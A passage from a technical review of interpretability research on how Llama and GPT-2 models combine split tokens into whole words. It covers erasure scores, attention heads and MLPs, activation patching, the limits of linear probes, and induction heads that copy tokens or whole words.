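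The script groups segments by their text, regardless of how the tokenizer split them, so two token sequences that spell the same word become one entry. This is sensible for a list meant for human readers, but it hides which sequence the model recognised. The script prints a list under the heading "Top 50 Vocabulary Entries", but Feucht's code neither sorts the entries across documents nor removes those that occurred once, so anyone who reruns it has to do both by hand.

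### What the lists contain

The top of the Llama-2-7b list for Wikipedia includes words such as "intermittently", "northernmost" and "Mediterranean", and names such as "Kuwait" and "Czech Republic". About three-quarters of the top 50 entries read as complete words or names.

Others have the wrong boundaries. "Enn State", presumably from "Penn State", has an average score of 0.608 over three occurrences, despite a scoring rule designed to penalise sequences that start too late. "Eurocop" and, on the Pile, "liquid cry" appear to stop before the end of "Eurocopter" and "liquid crystal". A shorter name can also outscore a longer one. In an article about an Australian swimmer, the highest-scoring segment was "Australian Institute" (0.579), although the text gave the full name, "Australian Institute of Sport".

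A few entries are complete phrases that don't obviously need a dictionary entry. The meaning of "began operations", for example, follows from its two words, so the argument from arbitrariness gives no reason to expect the model to store it as a unit. The phrase may still be common enough that the model does.

The lists for Llama-3-8b look quite different. On Wikipedia, they contain some names and words, such as "Chuck Liddell" and "Swahili", but also many of the site's stock phrases, including "1992 births", "its population was", "may refer to:" and "External links", which occurred 69 times. On the Pile, "reticulum" and "thank you for your understanding" appear among pieces of LaTeX, database commands and strings such as "e2d-d". One entry, ten tokens long according to the published count, is "game goes in extra time, if the scored".

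Results for individual documents look similar. In the article about the swimmer, Llama-3-8b's top segment was the start of a sentence, "After the Games she commented", with the punctuation on either side. In a question about JavaScript from the Pile, the top segment was "submodel" (0.559) for Llama-2-7b and "re really brave:" (0.634) for Llama-3-8b. On the project page, Feucht and colleagues cite two more plausible segments from the same question, "tl;dr" and "ugly workaround", as examples of internet language.

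They attribute the difference to Llama-3-8b's larger token vocabulary. More words are already single tokens, which would leave longer expressions and pieces of code for an implicit vocabulary. This may explain part of the difference, but not why the method finds so few of the words that the tokenizer still splits. Even if the paper's count of 91,935 last tokens of such words is too high, there were clearly many to find.

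### Precision and recall

There is no record of a model's real units, so Feucht and colleagues compared their lists with two substitutes: words that the tokenizer splits, and multi-token named entities found by spaCy. Precision is the share of the list that matches one of these groups, and recall is the share of a group that appears in the list.

| Model and documents | Sequences in the list | Words or named entities | Recall for split words |
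|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, Wikipedia | 1,808 | 44.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2-7b, Pile | 1,658 | 29.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8b, Wikipedia | 892 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8b, Pile | 819 | 3% | 0.1% |

The 44.9% figure may be too high. It is the sum of 30.6% for words and 14.3% for entities, and a name such as "Kuwait" belongs to both groups. If the calculation counted such names twice, the share of sequences that match at least one group is between 30.6% and 44.9%. The repository contains no script for this step, so we can't check this in the code.

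The test can also understate precision, because it counts legitimate items as failures if they are neither single words nor names. An idiom, a technical phrase such as "wild type" or a recurring piece of code fails even if the model does store it. A near miss such as "flat ninths" presumably fails as well. The paper also gives no baseline, such as the share of matches among randomly cut segments of similar length, so it is hard to tell how much of the 30.6% for words reflects the erasure score and how much would arise by chance.

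Because the list has no minimum score, these percentages also include the weakest segments. The top of the Llama-2-7b list looks better than the list as a whole, which suggests that higher-scoring entries are more likely to be real words or names. The comparison is loose, since judging by eye is more lenient than matching against a fixed set. Precision at several score thresholds would test this properly, but the paper reports only the totals.

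Recall is very low, though parts of the procedure would keep it low under any scoring rule. About 553 of the 1,808 Wikipedia sequences (30.6%) are split words. If these make up 1.6% of all split words in the comparison, there were around 35,000 to find. A word that occurs only once can't enter the list, and many words in a sample of this size occur only once. The script also limits the search by default to 128,000 tokens, about half of the Wikipedia sample. If the comparison used the words of the full sample, the method could not have found those that appear only in the other half.

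These limits don't fully explain the low recall. In the Monk sentence, the procedure had access to all 15 split words but recovered only five exactly. With the same documents and rules, recall was more than ten times lower for Llama-3-8b than for Llama-2-7b.

### The choice of the later layer

Feucht and colleagues chose layer 9 based on where probe accuracy fell, mainly in the curves for CounterFact subjects. They also repeated the segmentation for Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia with four other values of $L$.

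| $L$ | Precision, words | Recall, words | Precision, entities | Recall, entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.7% | 0.2% | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 30.6% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| 13 | 32.8% | 0.3% | 16.9% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 33.0% | 0.3% | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| 21 | 31.9% | 0.3% | 17.2% | 0.3% |

The paper concludes that recall is best at layer 9 and that later layers are otherwise roughly equivalent, with slightly better precision. The jump in recall is odd because precision hardly changes, so recall can be five to eight times higher at layer 9 only if the list there is also several times longer. These figures imply that the other layers produced a few hundred sequences each, compared with 1,808 at layer 9. Running the other layers on fewer documents, but still measuring recall against all the words in the full set, would produce the same pattern. The paper calls the comparison "a short ablation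 experiment" and doesn't give the number of documents or sequences for each layer.

The layer 5 result is harder to fit with the reasoning behind the score. Feucht and colleagues place the loss of token information at around layer 10, so a comparison that stops at layer 5 should miss much of it and pick out words less well. But its precision is within a tenth of a percentage point of the precision at layer 9. Either enough of the loss has already happened by layer 5, or something other than the loss determines how many of the accepted segments are words.

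## How do the layers combine several tokens into one word?

Feucht and colleagues describe erasure as a "footprint" of a mechanism in the early layers that forms lexical items, but they don't examine the mechanism itself in their experiments. Other studies suggest that it has two stages. Attention first brings information from a word's earlier tokens to its last token, and the MLPs then use it to produce a representation of the whole word. In Llama-2-7b, both stages are mostly complete for two-token words by the end of the third layer.

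Layer numbers are easy to misread in this literature. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* counts layers from 0, as Feucht and colleagues do. Kaplan and colleagues also count from 0 in their table of attention results, where the main effect is at layers 1 and 2, but their caption for the matching plot gives layers 2–3.

### Attention collects the pieces

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that language models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization. They removed single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring layers. Changing the middle layers left the models' predictions mostly intact, but removing the first layer ruined them. Early layers also gave a larger share of their attention to the five preceding tokens than later layers did. Both results are consistent with early layers collecting local context, but neither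 measurement separates words split into several tokens from other text.

Kaplan and colleagues took 5,571 words that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into two tokens, ran them through the model in their original Wikipedia context, and measured the attention weight from the second token to the first. An attention weight is the share of what one position receives that comes from another. For comparison, they also measured the weight from single-token words to the token before them, which belongs to a different word.

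In layers 1 and 2, attention to the preceding token was significantly higher within split words than between separate words, but from layer 3 to layer 17 it was significantly lower. After its early peak, this attention fell by up to about 90%. Words of three and four tokens showed a similar pattern. This comparison is especially relevant to an implicit vocabulary because, unlike most other experiments on the mechanism, it uses words that the tokenizer splits.

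Each layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own weights, and some seem to specialise in words split into several tokens. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) describes "subword merging heads" in the lower layers, which bring information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones. These heads were among the most important in their layers for the later pieces of words, but unimportant for other tokens.

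A high attention weight doesn't prove that the model needs the information. To test whether it does, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B text with one token per character, then blocked attention between characters that would normally form a single token. Blocking it in the first five layers substantially reduced the share of normal tokens that they could recover from the hidden states. Blocking it from early layers onwards also lowered accuracy on question-answering benchmarks.

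### Which tokens attract each other?

In the first layer of GPT-2, attention depends on the text in a fairly simple way. The vector at each position is still only the embedding of its token plus an embedding of its position number. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used this to study the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from its weights alone. Before the softmax, the score that one head computes from the current position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ is

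$$s_{i,j} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $e$ is a token embedding, $p$ is a position embedding, and $W$ and $b$ combine the head's learned weights. The $\sigma$ terms come from a step that rescales each vector before attention. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. Four compare the two positions by pairing token with token, position with position, token with position, and position with token. Of the other two, one depends only on the earlier token and one only on its position.

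The token-with-token term, $e_i W e_j^\top / (\sigma_i \sigma_j)$, shows which earlier tokens a head favours for a given current token. Kamoda and colleagues computed this term between the second token of a word and each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. With `iens` as the current token, `_sap` scored highest in both head 4 and head 7, as in "sapiens", and `Al` came second in head 7, as in "Aliens". Also in head 7, `Tok` scored highest for `yo`, and the highest-scoring tokens for `_Jackson` included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

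They then tested whether each head's ranking of tokens matches how often those tokens precede the current token in web text. They used AUROC, a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while head 1, which mostly favours copies of the current token, averaged 0.40.

Common pairs can score high on this test whether or not they form a unit. Head 7 also gives a high score to `_President` before `_Obama` and to `_aluminum` before `_chloride`. The weights therefore show how GPT-2 could collect tokens that often occur together, but some later step would still have to determine which pairs to treat as a word or name.

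The position terms make attention favour nearby tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position and another is wave-shaped, but applying the softmax to their sum concentrates attention on the last few tokens. Attention on real text followed this prediction in head 7, but in head 1 the preference for identical tokens outweighed the preference for nearby ones.

Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only part of detokenization. A token that is already a complete word doesn't have to be combined with its neighbour, so the model must be able to switch off attention to that neighbour, but they don't explain how. The full six-term decomposition also doesn't apply to models such as Llama 3, whose attention has no bias terms like $b$ and which handle position differently.

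### MLP outputs that carry the whole word

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the second stage in the MLPs of Llama-2-7b. They added typos to single-token words, which made the tokenizer split them, and compared each MLP's output at the last token with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For 70% of the words (85% according to their introduction), the closest embedding in at least one layer was that of the correctly spelled word. The match usually appeared a few layers earlier in the MLP output than in the hidden state, as expected if the MLPs supply the word.

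They then split words such as "eating" into a root and a suffix, and set to zero the MLP outputs at the suffix that matched the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers, or one or two of the 32 for each word. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little or no effect.

Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP outputs that pointed towards a word's embedding, then measured how close the hidden state was to that same embedding, so the fall in similarity is less surprising than it looks. It shows that the MLPs supply this part of the hidden state, but not that the model uses it.

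In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues tested directly whether the model could use a word that had been split. They took a country name that is normally one token, split it into two, and asked the model for the country's capital.

| Country name | MLP outputs removed | Correct capitals |
|---|---|---|
| One token | None | 95% |
| Split in two | None | 88% |
| Split in two | Random | 74% |
| Split in two | Those matching the country's name | 41% |

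The difference of 33 percentage points between the last two rows is good evidence that the model uses the name the MLPs supply. However, the random control removes the same number of outputs, but not necessarily from the same layers. If the matching outputs tend to come from layers that are also important for recalling facts, part of the difference could come from general damage to recall.

Yang and colleagues ran a related test on their character-level text. They subtracted each normal token's direction (the vector that represents it in the model's output matrix) from the hidden states at its characters, at every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly changed when they started late. In Llama-3.2-3B, they could recover only about a quarter of the normal tokens in early layers, but starting the subtraction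 there still caused a large drop.

The share of tokens recovered was a poor predictor of how well different models coped with text split into characters. In Qwen2.5-7B, recovery peaked at 51–55% depending on the benchmark, and splitting the text lowered accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, recovery peaked higher, at 56–71%, but accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. Qwen may represent words in a form that this decoding method misses.

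### Separating attention from the MLPs

An MLP can use information from earlier tokens only after attention has delivered it, so removing either component could prevent the model from combining the tokens into a word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter) compares pairs of words that share a token to separate the roles of attention and the MLP.

They took 8,933 English words that Llama-2-7b normally receives as single tokens and artificially split each into several tokens. The hidden state that the model produces for the unsplit word served as the reference. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between this reference and the hidden state at the last token of the split word, both taken at layer 30. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

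The way a word is split strongly affects what the model predicts next. After `_ad` and `vanced`, its predictions are close to those after the intact word "advanced". After `_advance` and `d`, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if `d` were the start of "draft" or "diet". Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the top prediction was the same as after the intact word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

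Each pair consisted of one split with high canonicity and one with low canonicity. In 6,409 pairs, the two splits had the same last token. For example, "poor" split into `po` and `or` had a canonicity of 0.91, while "error" split into `err` and `or` had 0.48. Because the last token is the same, the difference must come from what attention brings from the first token. In another 6,254 pairs, the two splits had the same first token, such as `fo` in "folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51). Attention delivers nearly the same information in these pairs, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last token.

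Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching, which means copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another. They copied the output of a single component at the last token from the successful split into the failed one. If the source was "poor" and the target "error", they measured how similar the target's final representation became to that of "poor". They reported the result as

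$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

where each $c$ is the similarity to the source word. On average, $c$ was about 0.43 for the failed split before patching and 0.95 for the successful one.

When the last token was the same, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component. The most effective MLP, in layer 2, closed 28%. Copying components from layer 0 had no effect, so information from the first token apparently hadn't yet reached the last one.

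When the first token was the same, copying layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying its MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention transmits information from the first token and the MLP combines it with the last. The MLP output could instead carry information about the last token alone, leaving later layers to combine the two. But the MLP in layer 0 also processes the last token, and copying its output didn't meaningfully reconstruct the word. This makes it more likely that layer 1 contributes something new.

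The attention result seems fairly specific to split words. On the same measure, the intervention closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Patching also made the model's top prediction after the failed split match its top prediction after the intact source word more often, in 27.6% of cases rather than 3.5%. Patching in attention output from an unrelated word raised this only to 3.9%.

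Three of the attention heads in layer 1 accounted for most of the effect, together closing 39% of the gap. Their output had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, so attention provides information about the first token rather than a representation of the whole word.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more tokens take more layers to combine. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six tokens and compared pairs that differed only in the first token, such as `_ant ic ipa tion` and `_part ic ipa tion`. They copied the full hidden state at the last token from one word to the other and recorded the first layer at which this closed at least 80% of the gap between the two. This was layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words.

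The middle tokens seem to pass information along. In `_ant ic ipa tion`, the position of `ic` can collect information about `_ant` that later positions can use. To test this, Busigin and Pinter replaced the middle tokens' hidden states in the successful run with those from the failed run. The middle tokens were identical in both runs, so their hidden states differed only in what they had collected from the first token. Replacing all of them at layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. Each middle token mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the middle token before it.

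Both stages appeared in all twelve models tested, the largest with 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers involved depended on positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of tokens. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each absolute position. Llama-2-7b and most other current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which makes the distance between two tokens directly available to attention. ALiBi does this too, by lowering attention scores as distance increases.

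| Positional encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Each number is the first layer at which copying the hidden state closed at least 80% of the gap. Other differences between the models, such as size, training data and tokenizer, didn't match this division. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile, but the two-token figure is layer 1 for GPT-J, which uses RoPE, and layer 5 for GPT-Neo, which learns absolute positions.

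Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with learned position embeddings need several layers to identify the preceding token before they can combine tokens into a word. They haven't tested this explanation, and Kamoda and colleagues found some evidence against it in GPT-2's weights, which make attention favour nearby tokens from the first layer. But this preference may be too imprecise, since combining a word's tokens requires attention to select exactly the right ones.

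### Does the MLP look up the word or compose it?

Kaplan and colleagues think the model retrieves words from its MLPs. They build on earlier research that describes an MLP as a key-value memory, in which a neuron fires when the input matches a stored pattern, its key, and then adds a fixed vector, its value, to the output. Their evidence is that MLP outputs match the whole word before the hidden state does, and that removing those outputs makes the word much harder to recover.

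Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word continuously. They multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP by a factor between 0 and 4. Average canonicity rose from 0.78 to 0.95 as the factor went from 0 to 1, and declined beyond 1. They say the lack of any threshold or sudden step rules out retrieval of a discrete stored entry.

The experiment doesn't really settle this, because it changes the MLP's output after the MLP has computed it. If the MLP had retrieved a stored vector for "poor", adding half of that vector would also produce an intermediate similarity to "poor". A better test would gradually change the MLP's input and check whether its output changes gradually or jumps from one word to another.

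The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because Kaplan and colleagues' "soft" lexicon is not a table with one entry per word. The studies also examine slightly different steps. Kaplan and colleagues find whole words in MLP outputs only from around layers 3–4 onwards, while Busigin and Pinter focus on layer 1. Early MLPs could combine the tokens into a vector that identifies the word, and later MLPs could use that vector to retrieve what the model has stored about it.

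Busigin and Pinter's result seems to contradict this, suggesting that the later MLPs are dispensable. They found that removing any single MLP after layer 3 left average canonicity above 0.93. But they removed the same layer for every word, whereas Kaplan and colleagues selected the one or two layers that carried each word. If different words depend on different layers, removing a fixed layer would affect few words and barely change the average.

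Even if composition were continuous, the model would still have to store the link between the tokens of a word like "patrolling" and its meaning, because that link is arbitrary.

### Predicting success from an early layer

If the model combines tokens this early, an early hidden state should already show whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter ranked the splits by canonicity and kept the top and bottom fifths. They then averaged the hidden states of each group at layer 2 and took the direction from one average to the other:

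$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

A split's score is how far its hidden state lies along this direction. On held-out words, the score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. A direction computed from words inside Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. The direction from isolated words reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. Leaving out the middle 60% of splits makes the task easier, so these figures would probably be lower for a full range of words.

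The method can't yet show which words belong to an implicit vocabulary. Canonicity compares a split word with its single-token version, but Llama-2-7b's tokenizer always splits some words, such as "Calgary", so they have no single-token version. Busigin and Pinter therefore excluded them. The direction could still be used to score these words, and the resulting ranking would be worth comparing with the erasure score, but there would be no reference for checking whether a high score was correct.

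### Does this process cause erasure?

None of these studies tests whether combining tokens causes the erasure effect. The causal experiments also mostly use single-token words that the researchers themselves split, whereas Feucht and colleagues observed erasure in names and in words that the tokenizer splits.

The timing is compatible with a causal link between erasure and combining. The erasure score starts from the hidden state after layer 1, where Busigin and Pinter found that attention delivers information about the first token, so a probe at the last token has something to recover. For two-token words, the model has done most of the combining by layer 2, but probe accuracy keeps falling until around layer 10. Erasure could therefore be a later step that removes token information the model no longer needs, rather than part of the combining.

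From layer 3 to layer 17, attention carries less information from the preceding token to the last token of a split word than to a single-token word. This may be one simple reason that information about the preceding token fades faster at the ends of split words. It wouldn't explain why the last token's own identity also becomes harder to recover, since that information was there from the start.

Researchers could test this directly with existing tools by removing the MLP outputs that carry a word and checking whether probes still fail to recover its tokens. They could also run the probes on good and bad splits of the same word. If erasure is a trace of successful combining, it should be strong at the end of `_ad vanced` and weak or absent at the end of `_advance d`.

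## Is the token information erased or only harder to read?

The erasure score measures a fall in a probe's confidence, which Feucht and colleagues interpret as information being "forgotten". Confidence could also fall because the probe can't read information that is still present. At `ary`, the last token of "Calgary", the hidden state could store the preceding token `g` in a form that no linear classifier can read, or in one that occurs only at the ends of words and that a probe trained on general text never learned. The model could also store `g` at another position. Later experiments suggest that the model can still produce at least some of a word's tokens, perhaps by reconstructing them from its representation of the whole word.

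### Different texts give different hidden states

In the strictest sense, the model almost certainly erases nothing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts lead to different hidden states at the last token in practically any left-to-right transformer. The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

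$$d(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the two texts, and $r$ is the final hidden state at the last token. The function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set where randomly drawn weights fall with probability zero. It can't be zero for every choice, because one can choose weights by hand that give the two texts different values of $r$. Training starts from random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that, with probability one, a finite number of gradient-descent steps will not move them into that set.

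The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. The group also searched directly for matching states and found none among the last-token states of 100,000 texts, which form about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. In a left-to-right model, the state at `ary` is the same as if the text stopped there, so the result also applies to words in the middle of a sentence.

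Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a text from left to right, using the hidden states at all positions of one layer. Once it has recovered "He left", `_Cal` and `g`, it runs the model on candidate tokens for the next position and keeps the one that reproduces the observed state. It recovered every token of 100 texts from GPT-2 Small and of 50 texts from a compressed Llama-3.1-8B. The state at a word's end therefore still identifies the current token if the preceding text is known. These results are not evidence that it also identifies preceding tokens, because SIPIT recovers `g` from the state at `g`, not from the state at `ary`.

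For an implicit vocabulary, it matters whether later layers can still access the token. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true in the sense that the state determines the input, but that sense is too broad to tell us much about erasure. By the same theorem, the state at the thousandth token of a text identifies the first token. SIPIT recovers the input by rerunning the model on one guess after another, which no later layer can do. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the difficulty as computing the input efficiently, since the states already determine it.

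### What a linear probe can miss

Suppose two entries of a hidden state have the same sign whenever the preceding token is `g`, and opposite signs otherwise. If positive and negative values are equally common, no weighted sum of the two entries reveals whether the token is `g`, so a linear probe would fail, but an MLP could easily compute the answer. An attention head passes on a linear transformation of each state, so it couldn't extract `g` either, though it could pass on both entries for a later MLP to combine. A linear probe therefore tests roughly for information that an attention head could copy directly, and may miss other information that the model can use.

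Training a separate probe for each layer removes one possible cause of failure. A model could change how it encodes every token between layers 1 and 9 without losing anything. If the change were the same invertible matrix $A$ at every position, so that $h^{(9)} = A h^{(1)}$, a layer-9 probe with the weights

$$W^{(9)} = W^{(1)} A^{-1}$$

would give exactly the same scores as the layer-1 probe. A new probe trained at layer 9 can find these weights. A single probe for all layers would fail, and its failure would look like erasure.

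But the layer-9 probe still has to work at every position. If the model applied a different matrix $B$ at the ends of split words, the probe would compute $W^{(1)} A^{-1} B h^{(1)}$ there. This gives the right token only if $A$ and $B$ act the same way on the relevant directions. One probe can learn to read two encodings if they use separate directions, but it needs enough examples of both, and rare tokens may have too few.

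*Inside the LLM Word Factory* gives an example of a linear readout failing in this way. At layer 2, Busigin and Pinter's direction for predicting successful splits, computed from isolated words, also worked on words in sentences. In deeper layers, its accuracy on words in sentences fell well below that of a direction computed from such sentences. Those layers still encoded the information linearly, but the original direction no longer captured it.

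The encoding may even differ from word to word. If the state at `ary` represents the city of Calgary, the tokens `_Cal`, `g` and `ary` can be inferred from it. A probe that has learned to recognise `ary` at the end of other words may not recognise it in this state, because it would have to learn the connection between a word and its tokens separately for each word. The state could then have lost its explicit record of the tokens even though the model can still spell the name, which is close to what the implicit-vocabulary hypothesis predicts.

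The effect also concerns only the last position. The 2024 paper reports a weaker fall or none at the position of `g`, and later tokens can attend to that position. Information about `ary` can also survive one position to the right, since hidden states usually contain some information about the preceding token. Even if the information at `ary` were completely deleted, the model could therefore still have information about how the text spelled the name.

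### Would a better probe settle the question?

Research on probing has mostly dealt with the opposite error, in which a probe succeeds because of what it has learned itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced control tasks to detect this. A control task gives every word a random label that stays the same in all contexts, so a probe can do well only by memorising labels. They define selectivity as

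$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective. A difference in accuracy between two layers therefore doesn't show which one represents a property better.

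This control doesn't work for token probes, because they have to memorise labels. If every token in the vocabulary got a random new name, a linear probe could reorder the rows of its matrix and keep the same accuracy, so its selectivity would be zero. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on related grounds, noting that the best model for such a task is "a pure memorizer".

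It would be more useful to measure how well a probe can guess the preceding token from the current one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for another purpose. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed, which depends partly on the state's original position. The control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, so a probe can learn only how often copying from each position succeeds.

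A control for erasure could shuffle the preceding tokens among all occurrences of the same current token. Most occurrences of "York" would still be paired with "New", but the label would no longer depend on the individual hidden state. The gap between the real probe and this control would show how much information a state carries about its actual preceding token, beyond what the current token implies. Without such a control, part of the fall in probe accuracy for preceding tokens could be indirect, because a probe also gets worse at guessing "New" from "York" once "York" itself becomes harder to read.

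A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, could show that the layer-9 state at `ary` contains information about `g` if it recovered `g` on new text clearly more often than the control. But failure wouldn't prove that the information is absent, because a probe's accuracy also depends on its design and training. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on more than their materials.

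If a probe identifies the current token better at a later layer than at an earlier one, and context can't explain the improvement, the layers in between must have kept information about the token. Later layers can't retrieve it from earlier positions, which never receive that token in a left-to-right model. Rizwan and colleagues found a partial recovery of this kind in text generally, though they didn't examine the ends of words separately. The argument doesn't work for preceding tokens, because attention can retrieve them from their own positions.

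### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

Copying can test what the model itself can still use. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied it in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Earlier research had found induction heads, which are attention heads that copy one token at a time. When a text contains `w`, `ax`, `wing` and later `w` again, such a head attends to the earlier `ax` and raises its probability as the next token. It can find `ax` because the state at `ax` contains the information that the preceding token was `w`. Feucht, Todd and colleagues call these token induction heads and describe a second type, concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names.

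To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues built prompts from a string of random tokens and a name, followed on a new line by the same random tokens and the first token of the name. In a corrupted version, they replaced everything on the first line with other random tokens, so the model had no name to copy. They then took the output of one head at the last random token of the second line and copied it from the normal run into the corrupted one. The token due next at that position is the first token of the name. If the head also raises the probability of the second token, $c_2$, one step later, it may be carrying the whole name. Its score is the average rise over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of 1,024 names:

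$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big( P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2) \big)$$

To find the token heads, they used random tokens instead of names and measured the rise for the first token.

The two rankings had little overlap. The concept heads were mostly in early-to-middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. Single heads had small effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b, in layer 14, raised the probability of the second token by an average of 0.11 percentage points, about ten times as much as the next head. However, in all four models, the largest rises for the second token were at most a third as large for random sequences as for names. This suggests that the heads copy meaningful units rather than several arbitrary tokens in a row.

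The two types of heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into `window`, `p` and `ane`, its token heads attend to `window` and its concept heads to `ane`. Across all heads in this model, the token copying score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept copying score at 0.44 with attention to the last token of a name. Some heads did both.

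Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words, followed by the start of a second list with the same words, their translations, their synonyms or their antonyms. They disabled the top heads of each type by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. In Llama-2-7b, this had the following effects:

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
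| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |

The model can still copy English words when either the concept heads or the token heads are disabled, because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, although disabling the concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling the token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two types of head may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on far less text.

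With 32 token heads disabled, the models began to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression that does the same thing, while the other models' versions of the code were not equivalent. These are single examples, so they don't show how often paraphrasing occurs.

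### What the heads can get from a word's last token

The concept copying score is the most relevant result on whether token information is erased. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b is several layers after the drop in probe accuracy, and heads of this type tend to attend to a name's last token. Yet their output makes the name's second token more likely. In a name of three or more tokens, the second token comes before the last, so the model can apparently still use the last token's state to help produce an earlier token that probes no longer read well from that state.

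This evidence is indirect. The score averages over names of different lengths, and in a two-token name the second token is also the last. The heads may also get some information from the name's other positions, since their attention can spread across them. The prompt already contains the name's first token, so the model could infer the second from a representation of the name, without an explicit record of its tokens.

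A translation experiment fits this last explanation. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian. They copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads into a run on a second prompt, which translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese translation of the word from the first prompt. These outputs therefore seem largely independent of the tokens that spelled the original word, and the model can turn them into new tokens. This is good evidence that the model uses representations of whole words, whether or not it erases information about the original tokens.

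Token heads could test this more directly. To copy "windowpane" token by token, a head at the second `p` has to find the position where the preceding token was `p` and copy the token there. That position is the earlier `ane`, the end of a split word, where probes recover both the current and the preceding token poorly. If the model had really lost this information by layer 10, token heads in later layers should have difficulty copying the ends of familiar words but not random tokens.

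The published experiments don't test this prediction. Any words in the random-token task occur by chance, and scores on the word lists depend only on the first token of each word. For example, when Llama-2-7b copies English words without its concept heads, `window` counts as a correct answer for "windowpane", whatever tokens follow it.

### Vector arithmetic

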